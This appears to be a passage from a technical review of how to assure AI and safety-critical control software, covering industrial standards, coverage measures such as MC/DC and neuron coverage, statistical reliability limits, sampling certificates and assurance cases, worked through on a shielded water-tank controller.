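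For each measurement, the checker finds all the paths between the two terminals and works out which relay contacts on them should be open or closed. It then calculates what a successful set of measurements would prove about the circuit, and rejects the plan if they would not show that every part works. This version covers wires, terminals and relay contacts but not diodes, resistors or capacitors, so it would need more work before use on complete circuits.

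*Mechanized result verification* describes a similar method for a translator that generates safety-critical software. An automatic prover checks certain conditions after every translation. A separate proof, done once with human help, shows that these conditions are enough to make the translation correct. The certificates in the hardware model checking competition use the same idea. A Safety Net instead compares a network's answers with its table before the flight.

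Result checking would suit a production scheduler, because a program can quickly test a finished schedule against its constraints. It is less suitable for live control unless there is a fallback, since rejecting a command leaves the plant without a command. It also needs a definition of a correct answer, which doesn't exist for a neural network that detects people near a machine.

### Industrial safety rules

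IEC 61508 is the main general standard for electronic safety systems. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in continuous use, the rate of dangerous failures must be below 1 per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and below 1 per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

Fernández, Darvas and colleagues cite IEC 61508's recommendation of formal methods in *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications*, which covers their work on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues add that the recommendation depends on how critical the component is. IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, recommends using formal methods to write requirements and having an independent body validate critical software.

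IEC 61508 is much less favourable to AI. The software part of its 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and Livingstone's mode recovery seems to be an example of this technique. A developer may still use it but must justify it to the assessor. It is usually simpler to keep the AI outside the safety function and have a conventional guard meet the required SIL.

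ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals more directly with AI in safety functions. It distinguishes between AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that engineers use only during development, and AI outside the safety function. A language model that writes PLC code belongs to the second group, and a learned controller behind an independent guard could belong to the third. The report also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, additional methods could fill the gaps, or no known methods are enough. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

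In the European Union, manufacturers must also follow the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. The published text originally said 14 January, but a 2023 correction changed the date. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This wording clearly covers a network that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose parameters stay fixed after training.

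The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour never make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at any time. A shield could enforce the limits on movement even if nobody can verify the network. The manufacturer would still have to show that the shield's sensors, timing and plant model are good enough for the real machine.

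## What do coverage measures tell us about AI software?

A coverage measure is the share of a defined set, such as the statements in a program, that checking has exercised. Manufacturers often quote one when an assessor asks how thoroughly they tested a machine. Low coverage means that much of the set is untested, but high coverage is harder to interpret because its value depends on whether the set contains the right things. For AI software, lines of code are usually a poor choice of what to count.

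### Statements, branches and conditions

Suppose the guard on the water tank closes the inlet when

(A and B) or C

is true. A means that the level is high, B that the pump has stopped, and C that someone has pressed the emergency button. The program is a single "if" statement with the command to close the inlet inside it.

Statement coverage needs one test, in which the formula is true and the command runs. Branch coverage needs two, one with the formula true and one with it false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires at level A, also needs evidence that each condition matters independently. For every condition, two tests must differ only in that condition and give different results. Four of the eight possible inputs are enough:

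| Test | A | B | C | Close the inlet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. Three tests are not enough, because they form only three pairs, and one pair would have to differ only in A, another only in B and the third only in C. This is impossible because if the first pair differs only in A and the second only in B, the third differs in both A and B. A formula with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

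These four tests catch many mistakes. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", test 2 would close the inlet when it shouldn't. But all four tests would still pass if the programmer replaced the "or" before C with an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one side is true. The program would then fail only when the level is high, the pump has stopped and someone presses the button, which is when closing the inlet matters most. MC/DC also can't reveal a missing condition. If the guard should also close the inlet when the level sensor fails, but the programmer left that condition out, no combination of A, B and C will expose the omission.

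There is only weak evidence that code coverage predicts how many faults a test suite will find. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found a fairly poor correlation. It also points out that no general method can decide which statements are reachable. A tester with 80 percent coverage may therefore not know whether the remaining code needs more tests or can never run.

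In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC in safety-critical software "extremely flimsy". They still consider DO-178C's requirement for MC/DC justifiable because it is only one part of a broader safety effort. This seems fair, but it means the good record of certified airborne software is not evidence that MC/DC is effective on its own.

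### Full code coverage of an untested model

A diagnosis engine takes its plant model as input. A test that simulates a stuck SV in the two-valve plant could run nearly all of the engine's code, from predicting readings to ranking candidates, without using the model's description of a PV that is stuck open. The test would then miss any mistake in that description. Menzies and Pecheur similarly describe the model as a huge choice space for the program that interprets it.

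The same problem arises in the tiny neural network with the output

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*),

which calculates the distance between *a* and *b*. Suppose training has produced a wrong weight, so that the first unit calculates ReLU(*a* − 2*b*). The code for a ReLU has two branches, one for positive inputs and one for the rest. A test with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 takes both, because the first unit's input is positive and the second's is negative. The output is 1, which is correct. One test has therefore achieved full branch coverage and missed the wrong weight.

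### Coverage of models and properties

For software with an explicit model, engineers can count the states, transitions or fault combinations that the tests have exercised. Full state coverage of the two-valve plant means visiting all 48 reachable hidden states, but the tests can still miss some transitions between them. For example, both valves can end up stuck open because SV stuck first, PV stuck first, or they stuck together. State coverage requires only one of these histories, and a diagnosis system that discards unlikely histories might handle one and fail on another. Transition coverage counts each transition separately but doesn't require every sequence of transitions.

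Fault combinations quickly become too numerous to simulate. The PITEX propulsion model has 535 components. Even if each could fail in only one way, there would be 142,845 pairs of faults and about 25 million triples. Livingstone PathFinder processed 50 states a minute. At that rate, simulating every pair once would take at least two days, and every triple about a year. PathFinder explored only a negligible share of the model but still found wrong diagnoses, so well-chosen tests can be very useful even when their coverage is low.

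A model checker that finishes its search has covered every reachable state, so state coverage is no longer informative. The remaining gaps are in the properties. One kind of gap is vacuity, when a property is true for a trivial reason. For example, the tank property G (level > 10 → inflow = 0) is vacuously true if the level sensor never reads above 10. A tool can detect this by replacing "inflow = 0" with "false" and checking again. The new property is still true, so the inflow condition had no effect on the result.

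Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* that typically about 20 percent of formulas were vacuous in the first verification runs of a new hardware design at IBM. In their experience, vacuous formulas always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. This evidence comes from one company, but few other coverage measures are linked so directly to real mistakes.

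Mutation coverage measures how much of the model the properties constrain. A tool makes a small change, called a mutation, to the model and checks the properties again. If they all remain true, none of them depends on the part that changed. Suppose an engineer has two properties for the two-valve plant: after a command to open, PV is open unless a valve is stuck, and after a command to close, PV is closed unless a valve is stuck.

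| Change to the model | "Open" property | "Close" property |
|---|---|---|
| SV ignores the command to open | False | True |
| A healthy PV never closes | True | False |
| SV opens when there is no command | True | True |
| The "open" switch never turns on | True | True |
| SV never sticks | True | True |

The two properties detect two of the five changes, so their mutation coverage is 40 percent. To detect the third change, the engineer needs a property stating that nothing moves without a command, and to detect the fourth, the engineer needs a property about the switches.

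The last change only removes behaviour, so it cannot violate a property about all paths. Detecting it requires a property stating that some path exists, such as EF (SV stuck), as in the reachability checks for Livingstone models. Even full mutation coverage would not reveal that the model omits leaks, because the tool changes only what is already in the model.

### Neuron coverage

RoboticLab's *Open issues of validating AI components* lists coverage analysis among the techniques that don't carry over to learned components, because a trained component has no code-like structure to cover. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage to try to supply one. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In their experiments, ten inputs ran all of a network's code but never activated more than about a third of its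 neurons.

DeepXplore altered images to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of wrong outputs. In one case, darkening a road image made a driving network steer towards a guardrail. DeepXplore identified errors from disagreements between the networks, so these results don't show how much neuron coverage contributed.

The tiny network shows the weakness of neuron coverage. The test with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 activates only the first unit. Adding a test with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 activates the second, and the output is again correct. Coverage is now 100 percent, but the wrong weight remains, and with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 the network outputs 0 instead of 0.5.

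Later variants are harder to satisfy. *DeepGauge* (2018) takes the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training, divides it into sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. It also counts outputs outside that range. Other researchers adapted MC/DC to neurons in neighbouring layers. All these measures describe how varied the network's internal activity was, not whether its answers were right.

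Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the link between neuron coverage and failures in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). Tests generated to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards a few classes. In the same year, Yan and colleagues found that searching for errors with the network's gradients (how its output changes as the input changes) worked better than searching for higher coverage. A 2022 replication confirmed this on a larger network.

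Supporters reply that the early measures were too crude because they treated each neuron separately. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023) measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, and reports that this reflects the diversity of a test suite and helps to find more varied errors. The reply is partly convincing, since the negative studies mostly examined older measures. But diverse tests only help to find errors, and nobody has shown what level of this coverage would make a network safe.

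More recently, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a language model's safety training, produce different neuron coverage from ordinary questions. This difference could help a filter recognise attacks, but it doesn't measure whether testing was thorough enough. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measure coverage of operating conditions instead of neurons. They consider coverage of a network's internal representation a useful complement but leave it to future work.

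### Situations and their combinations

Alexander and colleagues describe an imaginary courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up. It plans to stop on the grass but skids towards a group of children, because the grass is covered with snow and nobody had included snow in its requirements. Tests could run every line of its code and check every requirement without revealing the problem.

They propose measuring situation coverage, the share of a defined set of external situations that the tests include. The set might combine types of terrain, weather and road user. Because testers build the set from a description of the world rather than from the requirements, they are less likely to repeat the designers' oversights, but they can still overlook a condition such as snow.

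Testers can measure coverage by counting what is present in a test or what actually happens in it. Placing a parked car on the robot's route is enough to cover parked cars by the first measure, but the second requires the robot to overtake the car, which is harder to arrange because the tester has to predict the robot's behaviour. Counting only what is present can be misleading, because one test with snow on an empty road and another with children beside a dry road cover both snow and children without challenging the robot.

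Every such measure also relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, in all situations that count as equivalent. They say developers need a theory to justify this assumption, perhaps based on past accidents, and suggest planting faults in the robot to see whether the tests find them. In 2015 they believed situation coverage would be a cost-effective way to find faults, but left this for later experiments to confirm.

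The number of combinations explodes for situation elements just as it does for faults. Ten parameters, each divided into ten bins (ranges of values that count as equivalent), have 10¹⁰ combinations, or cells. At one test per second, covering them all would take over 300 years. Combinatorial coverage requires only smaller combinations, such as every pair of values. Any two parameters have 100 pairs of values, and a single test includes only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests. Those 100 tests would cover at most one cell in 100 million.

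This tradeoff can be worthwhile when one or two values are enough to cause a failure. Menzies and Pecheur note that for the Remote Agent's planner, the number of tests grew only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But some of that planner's later failures depended on three quantities. Covering every triple in the ten-parameter example would take at least 1,000 tests, which could still miss a particular combination of four values.

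### Covering an operational design domain

EASA requires developers to show that their test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), but doesn't specify how. Stefani and colleagues report that the earlier joint study by EASA and Collins divided the domain into parts and checked that each contained enough examples. In its case study, this meant looking at a chart of two categories, mission type and operating environment.

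Stefani and colleagues propose a more exact procedure:

1. Combine closely related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, if this doesn't hide differences that affect safety.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, from physics where possible and otherwise from data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with smaller bins where small differences matter more.
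5. Count the remaining combinations that contain at least one test, list the empty ones, and create new tests for them until none are left.

They tried it on VerticalCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance system for which DLR also built a Safety Net. Its five variables are the relative height, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives 55,296,000 combinations. Using only one bin each for the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advice reduced this to 192,000.

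The next reduction uses physics. Stefani and colleagues assume that the intruder flies level and that the drone or airliner carrying the system climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. If *τ* is the time in seconds until the aircraft are closest, they can come within 100 feet vertically only if their present height difference is at most

min(1,500, 100 + 53.3*τ*) feet.

With ten seconds left, for example, only differences up to about 633 feet matter. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. These two rules left 76,416 combinations.

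| | Before the two rules | After the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations with at least one test | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

The existing data had 1.97 million rows, but they were concentrated in relatively few combinations, and most shared a bin with other rows. The rules then removed more than two-thirds of the combinations that the rows covered. Nobody had designed these data for coverage, so the low result does not count against VerticalCAS. The list of 74,415 empty combinations is the useful result, because engineers can turn them into new scenarios.

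Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, which seems too strong for two of their choices. One removes aircraft that are moving apart. This assumes that they will continue to do so, but the network's advice can change that. If the aircraft is below an intruder and descending, with 40 seconds left, a faulty network could tell the pilot to climb into the intruder's path. The test should include this encounter because the network might give that advice.

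Giving the previous advice a single bin is also risky because VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advice. A test suite could cover all 76,416 combinations using only one network and leave the other eight untested.

Stefani and colleagues have also not yet tested the method on many dimensions, since only three variables in their study had more than one bin. They call the study a proof of concept, and they did not need to group any parameters. Reducing the ten-parameter example by 60 percent would still leave four billion cells. Statistical models of which conditions occur together don't help if the developer must cover every combination, however unlikely. A regulator could agree to exclude very unlikely combinations, but the developer would then need good evidence that they are unlikely.

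### How many random tests are enough?

Testers can also choose inputs at random and ask when more tests will stop revealing anything new. *Average Case Coverage for Validation of AI Systems*, a paper from the 2001 AAAI symposium, argued that search with random choices will, on average, adequately explore the reachable parts of a program. Menzies and Cukic present evidence for the same view in *Intelligent Testing can be Very Lazy*.

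If a failure occurs in a fraction *f* of runs, *n* independent tests have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of revealing it. A 99 percent chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes 4,603 tests. Menzies and Cukic consider such numbers much too high in practice, because real programs use only a small part of their possible behaviour. In one expert system, researchers found only 857 different inputs in 355 days of use, and 26 carefully chosen ones covered 99 percent of the others.

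They also compare two programs on six scheduling problems. One made random choices and restarted whenever it reached a contradiction. It solved every problem on every attempt, in 10 to 68 seconds on average. The other searched systematically, succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of attempts and took 66 to 255 seconds. A likely explanation is that a few variables often determine most of the others, which Menzies and Pecheur call the funnel assumption.

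These results support using random testing to find common behaviour with little effort. They provide much weaker evidence of safety, because a scheduler can stop at any good schedule, while a tester may need to find the one rare sequence that causes an accident. The race condition that stalled the Remote Agent had occurred thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Menzies, Cukic and Singh (2000), in *Testing Systems That Change*, similarly recommend average-case analysis for finding out what tests can reach, but not for locating or removing faults in mission-critical systems. About a third of the artificial programs in their simulations needed fewer than 100 random tests, but at least 13 percent needed more than a million.

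Walkinshaw and colleagues derive a limit from the theory of machine learning. For a program with *n* statements or blocks, they recommend at least

(*n* ln 3 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

random tests. The 3 appears because every test, only some tests or no test may run a given block. After this many tests, with confidence 1 − *δ*, the chance that the next one breaks the pattern so far is at most *ε*. It might break the pattern by running a block that no earlier test ran. The formula requires no analysis of the program, but the tester must draw all the inputs independently from one fixed distribution.

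The formula gives 199 tests for a small program that classifies triangles, with 16 blocks and both *ε* and *δ* equal to 0.1. The researchers also applied these settings to 7,198 Java classes. Among the classes that ran successfully, doubling the number of tests changed statement coverage by at most 10 percentage points in 99.7 percent of cases. The share of planted errors that the tests detected was similarly stable in 99.6 percent of cases.

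This is good evidence that random tests reach a plateau, but they can still miss rare behaviour. If each side of the triangle is a random whole number from 1 to 10, one test in 100 has three equal sides, and 199 tests have a 14 percent chance of including no such triangle. If the sides range from 1 to 100, that chance rises to 98 percent, but the formula still gives 199 tests. For *ε* equal to one in a million, it gives about 20 million.

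Coverage can also level off at a low percentage. Walkinshaw and colleagues ran a learned driving system 2,400 times in a simulator and measured coverage of 32 program files. Smaller random samples of the runs reached almost the same coverage as the full set, which reached only 9 to 64 percent, depending on the file. Some of the uncovered code may have been irrelevant to these drives, but more tests of the same kind would be unlikely to show which parts mattered. The figures also do not include the driving network's weights.

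### When coverage can support a safety claim

All these measures can reveal gaps, and vacuity and mutation coverage are particularly useful because they show which properties don't constrain the system. A measure must meet stricter conditions to support a claim of safety. The set of items being covered must include everything relevant to the claim, the checks must establish that the behaviour is right, and a result for one member of a bin must hold for every member.

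A complete model-checking run meets these conditions for a stated property of a stated model. A Safety Net meets them for agreement with its table at the listed points. Code and neuron coverage don't, because a test can exercise a statement or a neuron without showing that it behaves correctly on other inputs. Situation and ODD coverage come closer, since they count the conditions in which accidents happen, but one test in a bin shows only that the bin was tried. Stefani and colleagues describe their measure as necessary but not sufficient.

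For small networks with numerical inputs, engineers could replace that single test with a proof. A neural network verifier can check a property for every input in a bin, so engineers would no longer have to assume the network behaves the same way throughout the bin. VerticalCAS, including all nine networks and the diverging encounters, would be a suitable candidate. For a network that interprets camera images, nobody can define the bins precisely enough in pixels, so a safety claim would also need other evidence.

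## What evidence would justify relying on intelligent software?

"The controller is safe" is too vague for any evidence to support. A usable claim names the hazard, the rate at which people will tolerate it, the conditions of use and the confidence they require. For the water tank whose inlet a neural network controls behind a shield, the claim might be:

*With one inlet and an inflow of at most 2 units per step, the tank overflows less than once per million hours. Confidence: 95 percent.*

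The rate is how often accidents would happen, and the confidence is how sure the assessor is that the rate is that low. The claim also covers the whole installation, including the valve, the sensor and the shield. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) similarly begin by asking what the system is.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends aviation's seemingly extreme limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets this limit has about a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems.

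### Hours without a failure

The most direct evidence is a long run of the system without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). It equals 5 percent when *λ* = ln 20 / *n*, or about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a failure-free run of that length would be less than 5 percent likely, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

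| Tolerated rate | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the run raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

These figures hold only if the test hours represent later use. A tank that runs for years with a reliable pump provides almost no evidence about what happens when the pump stops. The software must also stay the same. After a repair or retraining, the count of test hours should restart from zero, because the change may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed.

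Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief with evidence. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for *T* hours without failure should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a limit ten times stricter, one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait on average over a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

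Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the fall in failure rate as bugs are fixed, using data from six experimental programs. For one program, they projected that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. They allow an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

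According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Some complex products do achieve very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But that evidence came from very many switches already in service, and a regulator has to decide whether to approve a system before it carries passengers.

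### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a program from the start. The program may be simple, its developers may have a good record, and they may have proved important properties of it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor combine such evidence with operating hours without claiming more than they believe.

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the program has no dangerous fault at all. Nobody knows what its failure rate would be otherwise, so the method assumes the rate that makes the prediction worst. If *p* is the initial confidence, the chance of a failure in the next *t* hours, after *T* hours without one, is at most the largest value over all *λ* of

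(1 − *p*)(e^(−*λT*) − e^(−*λ*(*T* + *t*))) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*λT*)).

A very high *λ* would already have caused a failure during the first *T* hours, and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon, so the worst value lies between them. With *p* = 0.9, the chance of a failure in the next *T* hours is at most 2.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for the ignorant observer. To predict a risk of one in a billion for the next hour, the assessor needs about 39 million failure-free hours instead of a billion.

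The gain depends on the prior belief and on how far ahead the prediction reaches. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate it at about tenfold in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They also describe bootstrapping, in which a few units enter service first and their failure-free hours justify deploying more. This seems a sensible way to introduce a new system, provided early users accept a less certain claim than later ones.

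The initial 90 percent still needs a basis, and one possibility is the developers' record. If nothing else is known and their last *n* products all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini give the next one an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success, which is 92 percent after ten. However, a product counts as a success only if it actually met the strict limit, and most developers can't show that theirs did.

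This method suits a short program, such as the tank's shield, much better than a learned component, such as the network behind it. A network that recognises pedestrians makes some mistakes in its developers' tests, so nobody can be 90 percent sure that it has no dangerous fault. With *p* = 0, the formula gives no useful bound.

### A certificate from sampling

If a network will certainly make some mistakes, a regulator could decide how many are acceptable and require a measurement. Levy and Perl proposed this in April 2026, building on an existing sampling method, RoMA.

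A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and a limit, *ε*, on the disturbances that the network must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then takes a random sample of images from the intended conditions of use. For each image, RoMA estimates how often a random disturbance would change the network's answer. An extension called gRoMA averages these estimates and adds a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is at most *δ*.

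The separation improves on asking developers to show that risk is "acceptable". Engineers can't derive *δ* from a design, because it depends on how much harm people will accept in return for the benefits. Anyone can also repeat the test against the same two numbers and see whether the network still passes.

The proposal is much weaker for certifying the failure rate in Levy and Perl's main example, an automatic braking system limited to one failure in a billion hours. They report no measured failure rate for the system and don't say how many images the test would need. Their margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and, like the generalisation bound in learning assurance, shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. A margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would last over 70,000 years. Levy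 and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative, but a tighter formula would not remove the problem. Even if the system made no errors, a simple count of failures would need 4.6 billion independent images, and the result would limit failures per image, whereas the target is per hour.

Another gap is that gRoMA tests disturbances only on images that the network already classifies correctly. A pedestrian whom the network misses in perfect weather therefore doesn't count as a failure, and the developer would have to measure such misses separately.

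The margin also doesn't cover errors in the bell curve that RoMA fits to each image. In one experiment on language models given text with random typing errors, the data often failed the test for a bell curve, yet two estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. Those values were around 94 percent, so the result is little evidence that estimates of very rare failures would be as accurate.

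A certified failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a network fails on 1 in 10,000 images in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. If 1 percent of the images are foggy, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,000. If that share rises to 20 percent in winter, the overall rate becomes about 1 in 480, even though the rate in each condition is the same. Levy and Perl accept that a material shift in the environment immediately invalidates the certified rate. They suggest a runtime monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe state when conditions leave the certified range. It would detect a sandstorm that nobody had planned for, but perhaps not a foggier winter, because each foggy image is within the range.

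A low average failure rate gives almost no assurance against an attacker. If one disturbance in a billion makes the network miss a pedestrian, random glare will rarely produce it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate because RoMA follows aviation practice and treats failures as random events. A proof that covers every input in the region doesn't have this weakness because it holds no matter who chooses the input.

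### From a proved property to a safe plant

A proof has weaknesses of its own, because several other things must be true before a proved property makes a plant safe. For the tank, they are:

| What must be true | How it could fail | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The property is the right one | It forbids overflow but ignores a furnace that needs the water | Hazard analysis by people who know the plant; checks for vacuity |
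| The model is faithful | It leaves out a second inlet pipe | Comparison with independent data from the plant |
| The tool is sound | A bug makes it report "true" wrongly | A certificate that a separate program checks |
| The installed code is the verified code | The compiler changes its behaviour | Proof about the compiled program; tests on the real controller |
| The assumptions hold in use | The level sensor drifts | Failure records, inspections and runtime monitoring |

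Littlewood and Strigini discuss two of these weaknesses. They expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs. The certificates in the hardware model checking competition are an example of such a technique. They considered the gap between a formal description and the real world more fundamental. A bridge designer can allow for this gap by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software usually has no comparable margin. The tank is partly an exception, because an engineer can set the limit at level 9 instead of 10.

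Engineers can test the model by checking whether its transition relation allows each change in the plant's records. Suppose the level is 6 and the inflow is 1. The model allows a next level of 6 if the pump is running, or 7 if it has stopped. A recorded level of 8 would show that water is entering from somewhere else, or that the sensor is wrong.

The replay detects behaviour missing from the model, which can invalidate a proof about all behaviours. A model that allows behaviour the software doesn't have will pass this check but, as with abstraction, the extra behaviour can't invalidate the proof.

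The data must be independent of the model. If engineers adjust the model until it fits a set of records, they can't use the same records to confirm it. Someone else should collect new records after the model is final, preferably from another season and with some deliberately caused faults. If 3,000 independent steps all fit the model, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 step in 1,000 would fail to fit it. Consecutive readings from a slowly filling tank are not independent, so the engineers would need a much longer record.

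Rare behaviour therefore limits proofs as well as tests. But with the proof, engineers need to know how often a familiar type of valve sticks, rather than how often a new neural network will request a disastrous command. Manufacturers may have millions of hours of records for the valve.

### A short case for the tank

An assurance case puts all this evidence into one argument that other people can examine. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts as a claim that is either true or false, evidence that establishes facts, and an argument for why those facts support the claim.

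The main claim for the tank is the one at the start, fewer than one overflow per million hours. The central argument is a proof: if the level reading is accurate enough, the valves respond in time and there is only one inlet, the shield prevents an overflow whatever the network requests. An overflow therefore requires one of these conditions to fail, or the shield's computer to break down. With invented rates, the case could continue:

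| Supporting claim | Failures per million hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The level reading is never too low by more than the design margin | 0.4 | Records for this type of sensor; comparison of two sensors |
| If the inlet valve sticks open, the emergency valve closes in time | 0.3 | Valve records; proof that the sensors reveal the fault early enough |
| The computer runs the shield correctly | 0.2 | Hardware records; tests on the installed unit |
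| Total | 0.9 | |

Other doubts are about whether something is true, rather than how often it happens. If the plant has a second inlet, for example, the whole calculation is wrong. Suppose the assessor sees a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important, a 1 percent chance that the proof is wrong, a 1 percent chance that the installed program differs from the verified one, and a 2 percent chance that the failure records don't apply to this plant. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most their sum, 5 percent, even if they are related, so the assessor can be at least 95 percent confident in the claim.

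The case does not depend on how well the network performs, so the factory can retrain or replace the network without revising the argument, as long as the shield and the plant stay the same. A poor network might still waste water or slow production, and ruling that out would need a separate claim.

### Confirmation bias and missing numbers

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they may collect evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been in service for more than 30 years.

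Critics also object that many cases don't indicate how confident the reader should be. A diagram can connect a claim to twenty reports without showing whether the remaining doubt is 1 percent or 40 percent. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini similarly complained that people combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, addresses both problems. Its users must look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be false. They record each one and either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. "The tank has a second inlet" is a defeater for the tank's case, and inspecting the pipes could answer it.

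Assessors should also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the model is complete. A careful inspection has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong if the model is complete, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. A clean inspection then raises the assessor's confidence to about 99 percent. A simulation that uses the same model will find nothing wrong in either case, so it leaves the assessor's confidence at 90 percent, however many hours it runs.

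This method works well against evidence that only looks impressive. It works less well against bias, because the people who search for defeaters can do so half-heartedly, and the percentages are still their judgements. An independent reviewer whose job is to try to refute the argument seems at least as important as the method.

Recent AI systems make it harder to keep a case valid. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list every hazard in advance. Assessors also often lack a reliable set of right answers. They may then have to argue that the AI is no worse than the people or the older system it replaces, which helps only if somebody has measured how well they perform. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that uses it, so earlier test results may not apply to the current version.

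Lee and colleagues propose templates for such arguments and a case that developers update whenever new test results arrive. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Templates should make cases easier to compare and gaps easier to spot, but they can't strengthen the evidence. Reviewers also have less time to find flaws in a case that changes every month.

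### Trust in the learned component, or outside it

A case for a learned component can either argue that the component is reliable or avoid relying on it. EASA's learning assurance, GE's work on a runway alignment system at level A and the proposal by Levy and Perl are all attempts to justify some trust in the component. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust it as little as possible.

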